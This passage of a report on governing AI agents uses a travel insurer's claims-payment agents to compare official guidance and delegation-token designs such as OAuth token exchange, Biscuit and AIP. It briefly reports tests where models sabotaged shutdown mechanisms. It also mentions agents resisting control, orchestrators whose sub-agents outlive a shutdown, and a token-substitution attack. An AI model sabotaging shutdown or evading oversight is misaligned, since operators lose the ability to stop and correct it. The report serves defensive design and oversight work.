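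The same tables of responsibilities raise a problem for AG-GV.2 because they list the Governing-Orchestrator Agent, which is software, as accountable for quarantining other agents. If the insurer copied this into its accountability register, no person would be accountable for a decision to stop paying claims. The Playbook, by contrast, refers to "accountable human(s)" who address changes in a system's accuracy. The insurer could let the software quarantine agents and still name a manager who is accountable for each quarantine.

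The Alliance has since taken up other work on agents, which also weakens the case for treating AAGATE as the standard route. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) describes AARM, an open specification that defines what a conforming system must do but not how to build it. AARM's optional requirements include exporting telemetry and restricting agents to the privileges they need. The Alliance has also agreed to take over the Agentic Trust Framework, which maps its controls to NIST's framework, among others. An insurer with three agents and an existing payment system may find a specification of required behaviour easier to adopt than a complete platform.

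### Errors in the mapping to NIST's framework

The draft has a table mapping its clauses to NIST's numbered outcomes, but at least six of the labels do not match the wording of *AI RMF 1.0*. The table below gives each outcome's subject in NIST's text, with an example of what the insurer could properly file under it.

| NIST outcome | Subject in NIST's text | Example from the insurer |
|---|---|---|
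| Map 2.1 | The tasks a system supports and the methods it uses | Settling small claims with a language model |
| Map 2.3 | Scientific integrity and the design of tests | How staff chose the claims for testing |
| Map 3.1 | Potential benefits of the system | Faster payment for delayed luggage |
| Manage 2.2 | Sustaining the value of a deployed system | Regular reviews of the orchestrator's performance |
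| Manage 3.1 | Risks and benefits from third-party resources | Checks on a language model bought from a supplier |
| Manage 4.1 | Monitoring plans after deployment, including appeals, incident response and decommissioning | The plan for monitoring the agents and retiring them |

If the insurer relied on the draft's labels, it could appear to have gaps in an audit even if it held all the right records, though the mistakes don't make the clauses themselves wrong. An auditor would expect to find evidence about suppliers under Manage 3.1, documentation of the risks that remain after treatment under Manage 1.4, and procedures for retiring a system safely under Govern 1.7 as well as Manage 4.1.

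The errors also suggest that nobody checked the table closely against NIST's text before the draft went online, which is another reason to find out how the Alliance reviewed the draft. NIST is now revising *AI RMF 1.0* and plans to update the Playbook afterwards, so even a corrected table may soon be out of date. The insurer would do better to file each record with the wording and version of the outcome it is meant to meet, as well as the outcome's number.

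## What Berkeley, the Five Eyes agencies, Singapore and NIST ask for

Guidance on AI agents also comes from a university centre, six cyber security agencies, the governments of Singapore and Australia, and NIST. The backers of these documents are easier to identify than those of the Cloud Security Alliance's draft, but most of the documents are also voluntary. The issuers largely agree that each agent needs its own identity, narrow permissions and continuous monitoring. They give much less guidance on how large a change in an agent's behaviour should set off an alarm.

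### Who issued the documents and how binding they are

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues wrote it, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Like the Alliance's draft, it extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to agents, and it is voluntary. PPC Land gives its length as 67 pages and a critique from Stanford gives 55, so there may be more than one version. A contract that cites one of its clauses should also cite the version.

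The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* appeared on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for developers, vendors and operators of agents. The guidance is advisory, and the agencies say it is general and does not replace professional advice.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed a framework for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. It launched on 22 January, according to the digital ministry MDDI's notice *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations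 remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

The wording is firmest in Australia, where the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) announced its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June 2026. The DTA calls it "best practice guidance" but expects government agencies that use or explore AI agents to apply it. Each criterion is something agencies "must" or "should" do. Many of the "must" criteria come with a list headed "This may include", so agencies have to meet them but can choose how. Private insurers could adopt the addendum but are not obliged to.

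NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asks, among other questions, how an organisation might identify its agents and how existing standards might need to change. It sets no requirements. Biometric Update reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses. These helped to shape ten design tenets, which NIST published on its blog on 27 October. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), written with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE, is a starting point for people who build identity systems. Organisations apply the tenets according to the risk of what their agents do.

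### An identity for every agent

The official documents all treat an agent as a separate identity that doesn't act under a person's login or a shared account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and listing it in a trusted registry. They say the organisation should refuse access to any agent or key missing from the registry, and regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. If the insurer did this, it would refuse access to an unknown agent that presented its own key, but a stolen copy of the payment agent's key would still work because that key is in the registry.

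IMDA adds that an organisation should record the capacity in which an agent acts, for instance on its own account or on behalf of a particular user. The insurer's records would then show that the payment agent sent a transfer for the claims manager. IMDA also wants each identity linked to an accountable party, which can be a person, a department or a supervising agent. The payment agent's entry could therefore name only the orchestrator, and an investigator would need the orchestrator's own entry to trace the transfer to the manager. NIST's tenets are stricter, since every agent has to be traceable to whoever launched it. Under the Australian addendum, the DTA requires agencies to make a human accountable for agents' decisions, even if the agents reach them over several steps.

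### Limits on delegated authority

IMDA recommends that no user be able to give an agent more authority than the user has, and that organisations clearly record such delegations. This applies attenuation to the first link of the chain. If the claims manager could approve only €500 per claim, she could not give the orchestrator a limit of €1,000. For the later links, IMDA recommends that authorisations generally be limited in time and "non-transferable". Taken literally, non-transferability is stricter than attenuation, because the orchestrator could not pass on even part of its own grant. The insurer would have to issue the payment agent's grant separately.

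The Five Eyes agencies accept that agents will delegate, but want limits on it. They recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges or "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". This could mean that an agent may delegate without approval as long as the grant expires and is recorded, or that it needs approval as well. The ambiguity would not affect the insurer's planned topology, which rules out any delegation the insurer has not approved. Operators could easily miss the recommendation because it appears under third-party components, in the part written mainly for developers and vendors. An insurer that buys its agents should ask the vendor how it meets the recommendation.

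The agencies also recommend setting privileges for each sub-task and revoking them when it ends. In the Australian addendum, the DTA requires government agencies to give each agent distinct access privileges and to prevent it from assigning itself more. These rules judge an agent's authority against its task, but neither document states the attenuation rule for every link, which is that an agent's authority must not exceed that of whoever delegated the task. An auditor could therefore conclude that a €1,000 limit suits the payment agent's work without noticing that the orchestrator's limit is €500.

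The Five Eyes agencies recommend that a central service verify an agent's identity and authority again for each request. To show why, they describe another hypothetical case, in which a company lets an agent sort customer support tickets and connects it to an outside scheduling component, with broad access from the start. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent keeps relying on permission decisions that it stored earlier, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

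NIST and IMDA both distrust limits that exist only in an agent's instructions. Biometric Update quotes NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and the tenets separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. The same report says that stopping a confused deputy requires a combination of delegation, least privilege (no more access than the task needs), separate policies and deterministic access decisions. IMDA recommends blocking a forbidden tool through access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it.

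One of IMDA's case studies describes an arrangement similar to the insurer's. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the thresholds for expense claims, and a limit on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware compares every action with the credential and blocks anything outside it. The limit applies to the whole transfer, so it would also prevent the excessive totals that attenuation does not catch. The case study describes Terminal 3's own product and includes no test of how well the controls worked.

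### What current identity standards cannot yet do

NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, according to Biometric Update. One reason, according to IMDA, is that most authorisation systems use fixed scopes, but an agent may need different permissions as its task and the risks change. Another is that most authentication systems are designed for a single, unique individual, so they work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or when agents create sub-agents. IMDA presents its recommendations as interim practice while the industry develops better methods.

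An earlier NIST post is more optimistic, describing existing ways of delegating access as adequate for many uses of agents. Its two examples for companies are OAuth 2.0, a protocol for giving a program limited access on someone's behalf, and SPIFFE, which gives programs verifiable identities. The two statements are compatible because the difficulty of delegating access depends on the system. The insurer's three fixed agents, which act for one manager, probably fit existing methods fairly well. An orchestrator that worked for several managers and started a new sub-agent for every claim would be harder to accommodate.

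The concept paper covers this problem directly. According to a summary by Attribit ID, a site about agent identity, the paper's areas include linking users to agents to keep people accountable and prevent agents from gaining privileges through delegation chains. However, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages may. If a traveller used a personal AI assistant to submit a claim, the project would help the insurer identify its own agents but not the traveller's.

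NIST plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example implementations built from commercially available technology. An Agent Interoperability Profile is also due in late 2026. The profile is missing from Biometric Update's account of NIST's next steps, so an organisation should check its status before planning around it.

### Decisions that people should keep

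The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The insurer would find this hard to follow because its agents send money, and a claim for a hospital bill may include a medical certificate. It could let the agents handle claims for delayed luggage and leave medical claims to staff, but even a small payment is difficult to recover once it has left the bank.

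The agencies also recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. The insurer could follow this advice by having ordinary software, rather than the orchestrator, apply a written rule for referrals.

IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need human approval. It also describes letting an agent make small payments alone while a person approves those above a set limit. Both are options in voluntary guidance, so the insurer could defend letting its agents pay small claims without review, provided it explained its choice of limit.

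Another of IMDA's case studies suggests that this defence has limits. Dayos, an enterprise software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how serious an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review is realistic. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes changes to permissions. Dayos accepts the fortnightly audit because every action in the first group is reversible. The insurer's agents would make 2,520 payments in two weeks, few of them easy to reverse, so the same audit schedule would be much riskier.

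Human approval can also become a formality. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because a low rejection rate or very short response times may mean they are no longer checking properly. Reviewers might also change little because the orchestrator is making good suggestions, so the insurer would need to interpret these figures together with the referral rate.

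### Monitoring for changed behaviour

The Five Eyes agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when an attacker uses its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from poor choices during setup, such as checking permissions only at startup.
- Behaviour risks cover unexpected or harmful actions. An agent told to keep a system running might, for example, disable security updates to avoid restarts.
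- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, as when one agent invents a fact and others accept it.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused a result, such as a wrong payment.

Drift could fall under more than one category and has none of its own. The chart would show the same fall in the insurer's referral rate whether the orchestrator had become less cautious, which would be a behaviour risk, or the document-reading agent had started guessing missing dates, which would be a structural one.

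The agencies recommend using rules or behavioural baselines to detect unusual patterns and trigger alerts or pauses. They say operators should monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and compare its stated intentions with what it does. Several independent monitors should check one another, and agents should not be able to write to the logs. The agencies use "drift" for changes in an agent's goals, in data, and in identities and privileges. None of these uses quite matches behavioural drift, but the advice on behavioural baselines could cover it.

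The agencies also connect monitoring to authority more clearly than most other documents. They recommend reducing the trust placed in an agent that behaves anomalously, and setting rules that automatically restrict its permissions. If the referral rate fell sharply, the insurer could lower the orchestrator's limit from €500 to €100 while staff investigated. The agencies acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that important entries can get lost in long, repetitive logs. A detector tuned to normal behaviour may also miss an impostor using a trusted agent's identity.

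IMDA describes three sources of alerts: fixed thresholds, statistical detection of outliers, and agents that monitor other agents. For example, too many repeated tool calls within a set period could trigger an alert, but IMDA doesn't specify the number or the period. It recommends matching the response to the risk, from a scheduled review to an immediate halt. It mentions "model drift" only as a reason to continue testing after deployment.

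IMDA's advice on change management may be more useful to the insurer. It recommends deciding in advance which events should start a review, including a new model, a modified tool, a different business context, new regulation or anomalous behaviour. A new model could require a full governance review, while a minor change to the agent's instructions could require a lighter one. But IMDA also warns that small modifications can have cascading effects. At the insurer, one sentence telling the orchestrator to accept claims without a boarding pass could halve the referral rate. The insurer should therefore classify a change by its measured effect as well as its size.

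In the Australian addendum, the DTA requires agencies to monitor agents continuously. The possible methods it lists include monitoring for goal drift, the sequence of agents' actions and changes in authorisations, as well as alerts for high processor use. An agency could therefore concentrate on technical measures and learn little about its agents' decisions. *Statement 38* of the main standard partly closes this gap by requiring agencies to monitor performance and "AI drift" against pre-defined metrics. This is the closest these documents come to a duty to measure drift, because an agency must choose its measures beforehand. However, it does not have to justify them or state how much change it will tolerate.

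NIST's tenets provide for a tamper-evident record of each agent's actions, which the agent cannot alter. The insurer could use such records to trace a payment and calculate the referral rate. The project is about identity and authorization, so it is not a source of advice on what to compare that rate with.

### The Stanford critique of the Berkeley profile

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argues that the Berkeley profile's controls assume agents lack the behaviour the controls are meant to address. It says Madkour and colleagues recognise that agents make long plans, delegate and sometimes resist control, but recommend controls for a system that takes one reviewable action at a time.

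The first example is Map 3.5, which covers human oversight. Organisations set checkpoints triggered by a quantity, such as how long an agent has worked unsupervised or how many requests it has sent to other software, or by an event, such as a request outside its scope. The critic objects that an agent can search, retrieve data, delegate and revise its work in a single run, so it may have made the important decisions before the count reaches its threshold. If the insurer placed a checkpoint after every 50 payments, about €5,550 would have left the bank before anyone checked.

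This is a good objection to counting but a weaker one to the other kind of checkpoint, because software could stop an out-of-scope request before executing it. Each tool call is a separate request that ordinary software carries out, so a checkpoint would fit there, although the critic also claims that agents do not work in discrete steps. The critic's own remedy, human approval before certain actions, depends on such a step too.

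The objection to kill switches is stronger. Under Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4, organisations provide for automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards against agents that try to avoid either. The critic argues that Manage 2.4 treats shutdown as stopping a single agent, but stopping an orchestrator does not stop the sub-agents it may already have started and given credentials.

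Madkour and colleagues cite evidence that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests, but according to the critic, they do not explain how the mechanisms they recommend would withstand such sabotage. The test results do not show how often deployed agents would do this, but they are a reason to put the shutdown switch where the agent cannot influence it. For example, the bank's interface could refuse the payment agent's token whether or not the agent had stopped.

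The critic's last objection is to the profile's recommendations on scope, which include six levels of autonomy, from L0 to L5, and permissions based on an agent's role and least privilege. The critic considers these suitable for static systems but not for agents that choose tools and delegate in ways nobody planned. The criticism goes too far if it means that fixed limits are useless, because an enforced limit of €500 prevents a payment of €50,000 however the orchestrator changes its plan. But a fixed limit does not establish whether a payment of €480 is appropriate. The critic's proposal to compare intended actions with approved ones in a dry run could help with that.

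The profile shows that Madkour and colleagues saw the problem. This is a partial defence, but it doesn't answer the objection that their controls fail to solve it. They acknowledge that existing frameworks concentrate on models and may be insufficient for agents, and in Map 3.3 that an agent's scope can expand and contract with its objectives. They also treat agents as untrusted, because tests have shown that agents can behave subversively. The critic approves of this approach and calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents. The critic also has an interest, since the post promotes the critic's own catalogue of 48 controls and reports no test of any of them.

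### The documents compared

The table compares the documents on six requirements. The Berkeley row is based on Stanford Law School's account, and the NIST row is based on Biometric Update's. A dash means the account does not mention that requirement.

| Document | Named owner | Narrowed authority | Chain records | Continuous monitoring | Drift named as such | Thresholds given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
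| Berkeley profile | – | Yes, by role and least privilege | – | Checkpoints based on time, requests or scope | – | Types, no values |
| Five Eyes guidance | Yes | Yes, for each task | Yes, with expiry times | Yes | Yes, mainly as "goal drift" | No |
| Singapore framework | Yes, but possibly a supervising agent | Yes, within the user's own permissions | Yes, for delegations by users | Yes | Briefly, as "model drift" | Types, no values |
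| Australian addendum and main standard | Yes, required | Yes, required | Logs of exchanges between agents, as an option | Yes, required | Yes, as "goal drift" and "AI drift" | Agencies set their own metrics |
| NIST design tenets | Traceable to whoever launched the agent | Yes, minimal, temporary and revocable | Tamper-evident record of actions | – | – | – |

The documents agree most on authority. An insurer that gave each agent its own identity, limited its permissions to its task, recorded every grant and made a person accountable would meet most of these documents' guidance on delegation. It would still have to add two rules of its own, because the texts from the Five Eyes agencies, Singapore and Australia do not require each delegation in a chain to stay within the authority of the one before, and they have no general rule for the combined total of several grants.

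Continuous monitoring also has broad support, but the same three texts set no maximum detection delay. An insurer could therefore call its monitoring continuous if software checked the referral rate every evening, or if it recorded everything but read the logs only once a month, after 5,400 more payments.

They also leave the baseline undefined. The Five Eyes agencies recommend behavioural baselines without specifying which behaviour to record or for how long, and the Australian standard leaves the choice of metrics to each agency. The insurer would have to decide how many weeks of claims to include, how far the referral rate may fall, and how many false alarms its staff can handle.

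## Granting authority and passing it down the chain

A token can only enforce limits that somebody has already set, so the insurer needs a written grant before it chooses a token format. It then has to decide whether its agents will use the claims manager's own login, tokens that a central server issues at each step, or tokens that the agents can narrow themselves.

### The written grant

People usually give agents work in ordinary language. An instruction such as "Settle today's claims" states a goal but leaves the model to infer which actions it covers. It lacks what Surapani and colleagues call an "authorization envelope", a structured record of the operations, objects and recipients that a task allows, with its time window and delegation depth. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) notes that a button click clearly records what a user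 wanted. An agent, however, may have to infer its instructions, and how much authority they carry, from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice.

The insurer's entry for one day could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grant number | 2026-11-02-A, which every token must carry |
| Principal and accountable person | The claims manager |
| Recipient | The orchestrator, in the version approved for travel claims |
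| Permitted actions | Read the day's claim files, approve or refer claims, have approved claims paid |
| Limits | €500 per claim and €20,000 for the day, counted across all agents |
| Who may delegate | Only the orchestrator, and only to the two agents below |
| Document-reading agent | May read the day's claim files |
| Payment agent | May pay up to €500 on a claim the orchestrator has approved, may not open medical certificates |
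| Never delegated | Approving claims, changing a traveller's bank details, raising a limit, adding a tool or an agent |
| Maximum depth | Manager to orchestrator to sub-agent, with no further step |
| Valid | 2 November 2026, 08:00 to 18:00. Sub-agents' grants end at the same time or earlier |
| Early end | Any change to the model, tools or instructions suspends the grant until the manager renews it |

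The list of powers that nobody may delegate prevents some harmful combinations of powers that look harmless separately. If the orchestrator could delegate its power to approve claims to the payment agent, that agent could approve a claim and then pay it. The list also includes some powers the orchestrator doesn't hold, such as raising a limit. Listing them shows a developer who later adds a tool that the orchestrator was deliberately not given those powers.

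The entry spells out the permitted steps because a number alone is ambiguous. One protocol described below counts only the delegations after the manager's grant, so this chain has a depth of 1, while another counts a record for each agent, which gives a depth of 2. An engineer who copied "maximum depth: 2" from the second system to the first could let the payment agent start sub-agents.

Surapani and colleagues use the term "tool-set drift" for changes in an agent's tools that let it do more without a change to its code. For example, an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments, or a supplier may change the description of an existing tool. The researchers recommend a new approval or a new scope whenever this happens.

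### When an agent borrows a person's credential

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it the user's own password or token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) calls this kind of arrangement impersonation, in which the receiving system cannot tell the borrower from the owner within the rights that the credential covers. According to South, systems often log an agent's calls exactly as they log the user's own.

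Suppose the claims manager pays one claim of €480 herself and the payment agent, using her login, pays another. The log shows two payments by the manager. If the second is fraudulent, an investigator can't tell from the log whether she made it or an agent followed an instruction hidden in a receipt. The insurer would also find it harder to detect drift, because telemetry based on that log would mix the agent's behaviour with hers.

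Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a blog post, describes two more practical problems. The agent gets all of the person's permissions, however small its task, and the organisation can't withdraw the agent's access without locking out the person. A shared account for all three agents would keep the manager's name out of the log, but the insurer still wouldn't know which agent had acted. OpenAI had this problem with the shared repository credential before the attack on Hugging Face.

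South recommends replacing impersonation with delegated authority, in which the agent proves what the user has allowed and remains identifiable as a separate party. NIST's tenets and the other official documents also recommend this. The agent's token must then name both the person and the agent.

### OAuth token exchange

Since January 2020, the OAuth 2.0 protocol has had a standard way to name both the party delegating authority and the party acting on it. Jones describes it in RFC 8693, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards.

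To delegate, a program sends an authorization server two tokens. The subject token represents the person on whose behalf the agent will act, and the actor token represents the agent. The server validates both, applies the organisation's policy, and can then issue a new token that names both parties. When the insurer's orchestrator needs to call the payment agent, it could obtain a token with this content:

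```json
{
  "iss": "insurer-auth-server",
  "aud": "payment-agent",
  "exp": 1793638800,
  "scope": "payments:send",
  "sub": "claims-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the claims manager as the subject, and "act" identifies the orchestrator as the actor. The token is meant only for the payment agent, which appears under "aud", for audience. The "exp" field gives the expiry, 18:00 Central European Time on 2 November 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. A real token would also carry the grant number and the server's signature, so that nobody could alter these fields unnoticed.

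The payment agent can't use this token at the insurer's payment gateway, because the gateway isn't the audience. It exchanges the token for another:

```json
{
  "iss": "insurer-auth-server",
  "aud": "payment-gateway",
  "exp": 1793638800,
  "scope": "payments:send",
  "sub": "claims-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" always identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest. The gateway can now log that the payment agent sent the money on behalf of the claims manager, at the orchestrator's request.

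However, RFC 8693 requires the gateway to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when deciding whether to accept the payment. The standard describes earlier actors as "informational only". If an unapproved agent had taken the orchestrator's place, its name would appear in the log, but a gateway that followed the standard would not refuse the payment for that reason.

The insurer can enforce its planned topology one step earlier, when the authorization server decides whether to issue the token. RFC 8693 defines an optional "may_act" field that names a party allowed to become the actor. If the orchestrator's token named the payment agent there, the server could refuse an exchange by any other agent. This works only if the server applies this policy, which the standard leaves to each organisation.

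The nested fields identify the earlier actors but don't record what each one was allowed to do or until when, which an auditor would also need to know. The token above shows that the orchestrator came before the payment agent, but not whether the payment agent's authority lay within the orchestrator's. RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Attenuation, like the topology, depends on the server's policy, and the insurer has to keep the server's records to prove it.

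Another difficulty is that the "scope" field is a list of words such as "payments:send", with no natural place for a limit of €500 or a claim number. Surapani and colleagues point to a later extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that adds structured details about a transaction. The insurer could use it to specify a single payment of €480 on a particular claim.

After an exchange, extending the old token does not extend the new one, and revoking the old one does not necessarily revoke the new one. If the manager withdrew the orchestrator's authority at noon, the payment agent's token could still work until 18:00 unless the insurer had arranged for the revocation to cover it too.

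Darinor describes an attack on the exchange itself, which was reported to the IETF's OAuth mailing list in February 2026. A compromised program presents a subject token from one task with an actor token from another, and the server signs a token for a delegation that never took place. Darinor's post is this report's only source for the attack, so the account deserves some caution, but the attack is plausible because the standard lets each implementation decide what makes a token valid. The insurer could prevent it by having its server refuse any pair of tokens with different grant numbers.

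South concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation while the user waits. They may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries or keep working long after the user has left. The insurer's payments cross such a boundary when they reach the bank. South describes a gateway that could help by reading the detailed token, recording both names, and then contacting the older system with the simple key it accepts. The bank would see only the insurer, but the insurer's log would show who had acted for whom.

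### Current IETF drafts

Several people are trying to fill these gaps with Internet-Drafts, proposals that anyone can submit to the IETF. A draft expires after about six months unless renewed, and publication does not mean the IETF has endorsed it.

The token exchange standard permits nested actors but, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating the chain through several exchanges. The paper defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. An insurer might want partial disclosure if the bank needed proof of authority but had no reason to learn how the insurer organises its agents. The June version expires on 17 December 2026.

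Tokens from different systems may also describe actors differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent structure for several types of OAuth token and a way to classify actors. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (IETF, 2026), adds a signed receipt at each step to record which issuer added the actor. The receipts are linked, so a recipient can check earlier steps without relying only on the server that issued the latest token. This would matter more if the insurer and a claims-handling company each ran their own server.

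Darinor also describes a first draft from an IETF working group on workload identity. The draft combines signed receipts with tokens that last 15 minutes, and a server enforces the narrowing of authority. Revoking the first grant would revoke every token derived from it.

None of these drafts is a safe basis for a long contract yet. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, surveyed four other drafts from early 2026 and found that one still had "TODO Security" in place of its authorization section. The insurer can use RFC 8693 now and add the grant number and narrowing policy itself, but it should expect to change the format if one of the drafts becomes a standard.

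### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With token exchange, the orchestrator has to contact the authorization server whenever a sub-agent needs a narrower token. Macaroons and Biscuit let the holder add a restriction without contacting the server, and the next holder cannot remove it.

A macaroon is a token with a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a short code at the end. The code comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer starts with its secret key k and the token's identifier. Each new restriction r then uses the previous code as its key:

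t₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, r₁)

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, r₂)

Suppose r₁ is "up to €500, until 18:00" and r₂ is "only claim 4071". The orchestrator holds t₁, computes t₂, and gives the payment agent both restrictions and t₂, but not t₁. The payment agent can add a third restriction. It can't remove the second, because that would require t₁, and it can't change €500 to €5,000, because the changed restriction would need a different code. The gateway knows k, so it can recompute the code and compare it with the one on the token. It then checks that the payment satisfies every restriction.

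The weakness is that the gateway needs the secret key. Prakash notes that anyone who can verify a macaroon can also forge one. That may be acceptable while the insurer runs the gateway, but if the bank did the checking, it could create grants in the claims manager's name.

Prakash also considers caveats too simple for time and budget limits. Surapani and colleagues disagree, at least about time, and describe an orchestrator adding a time limit, a use limit or a permitted recipient, as long as the receiving system understands the restriction. Their view is more convincing for the insurer's limits, because checking either a deadline or a maximum amount takes only an easy comparison. A policy with many conditions would need a more expressive language.

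Biscuit avoids the shared secret by using digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can produce. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. The issuer signs the first, which contains the public key for checking the second. Whoever adds the second block signs it with the matching private key and includes a public key for the third. To delete the latest block, a holder would need a private key that the previous holder had not passed on.

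The restrictions in a Biscuit are short logical rules written in a language called Datalog. The payment agent's block could contain a rule that the tool must be "pay" and the amount no more than 50,000 cents. The gateway accepts the payment only if every rule in every block holds. A later block can add rules but can't cancel earlier ones.

Tomašev and colleagues proposed delegation tokens for agents based on macaroons, but Prakash notes that they did not publish an implementation. Biscuit has libraries in several programming languages, but it is only a token format, so two organisations that use it still have to agree on how to name agents, where to find their keys and how to send the token.

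### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash designed the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) to supply those missing parts. For a chain of agents it uses Biscuit tokens with three kinds of block:

- An authority block, signed for the person or system that starts the chain, sets the scope, budget, maximum depth and expiry.
- A delegation block names the agent that passes authority on and the one that receives it, narrows the scope, and must include a reason for the delegation.
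- An optional completion block records the result and the cost.

For the insurer, the claims manager's system would sign an authority block for the orchestrator. The orchestrator would add a delegation block for the payment agent, with a limit of €500 and a reason such as "pay claim 4071". If the orchestrator started a sub-agent for a single claim, it could create a key pair for that agent and give it a token that expired within minutes, with no central registration.

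Prakash ran the speed tests on one Apple computer. The figure of 0.049 milliseconds is the Rust version's average time to verify a token over 1,000 repetitions. That test used AIP's compact format, an ordinary signed token for a single step, so it didn't measure a delegation chain. In a separate test of chained tokens, with 100 repetitions at each depth, verification in Rust took 0.292 milliseconds with one delegation and 0.745 with five. The first delegation added 388 bytes in the Python version and 420 in Rust, and each later one added about 340 to 380. The insurer's chain, with one delegation, would need less than a kilobyte.

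Prakash also ran ten complete delegations between two agents based on a Google language model. AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749, less than a thousandth, because the models' own work took nearly all the time. The agents connected to each other only within one machine, so the test doesn't show how AIP would perform between two companies. Speed is still unlikely to be a reason to reject AIP, since at 180 payments a day, even a delay a hundred times as long would add up to less than a minute.

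The security test consisted of 600 attempted attacks, and AIP rejected them all. These were six kinds of attack, repeated 100 times each:

| Attempted attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the delegated scope | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating beyond the maximum depth | Rejected | Accepted |
| Presenting an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
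| Delegating without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
| Altering a token | Rejected | Rejected |

The evidence is weaker than the number 600 makes it look, because a signature check gives the same answer every time it receives the same kind of faulty token, so repeating the test adds little. The test shows that the software applied six of its rules correctly. It doesn't measure how often AIP would stop real attackers, who would look for other methods.

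The comparison also favours AIP because the ordinary tokens in the test had no rules about depth or reasons. The insurer could add both rules to an authorization server. Prakash acknowledges that AIP still needs a controlled comparison with a real OAuth system. His survey of eleven other approaches similarly favours AIP, which he credits as the only one with all seven properties he chose. He also says token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, although RFC 8693 permits one through nested actors.

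The test excluded several attacks because AIP isn't claimed to stop them. A thief can use a stolen token until it expires. A receiving system that skips its checks will accept anything, and a dishonest agent can give a false reason or result. AIP's budget is also a ceiling for each token rather than a running balance, so other software still has to track the combined total.

### Human Delegation Provenance

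AIP is meant to restrict agents as well as record what they do, while the Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) concentrates on the record (Dalugoda, 2026). HDP produces a token that records which person authorised a task, what that person allowed and which session the permission belongs to. Each participating agent then adds a signed record, called a hop, with its identity, the time and a summary of what it intends to do.

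The issuer first signs the person's grant. If this signature is σ₀ and the records are h₁, h₂ and so on, the signature on record n is:

σₙ = Sign(k, [σ₀, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁, hₙ])

The calculation includes the earlier records and their signatures. For the insurer, h₁ would be the orchestrator's record and h₂ the payment agent's. If someone later changed "pay claim 4071" in the orchestrator's record, both signatures would fail. A checker needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time, so it can work without a network connection.

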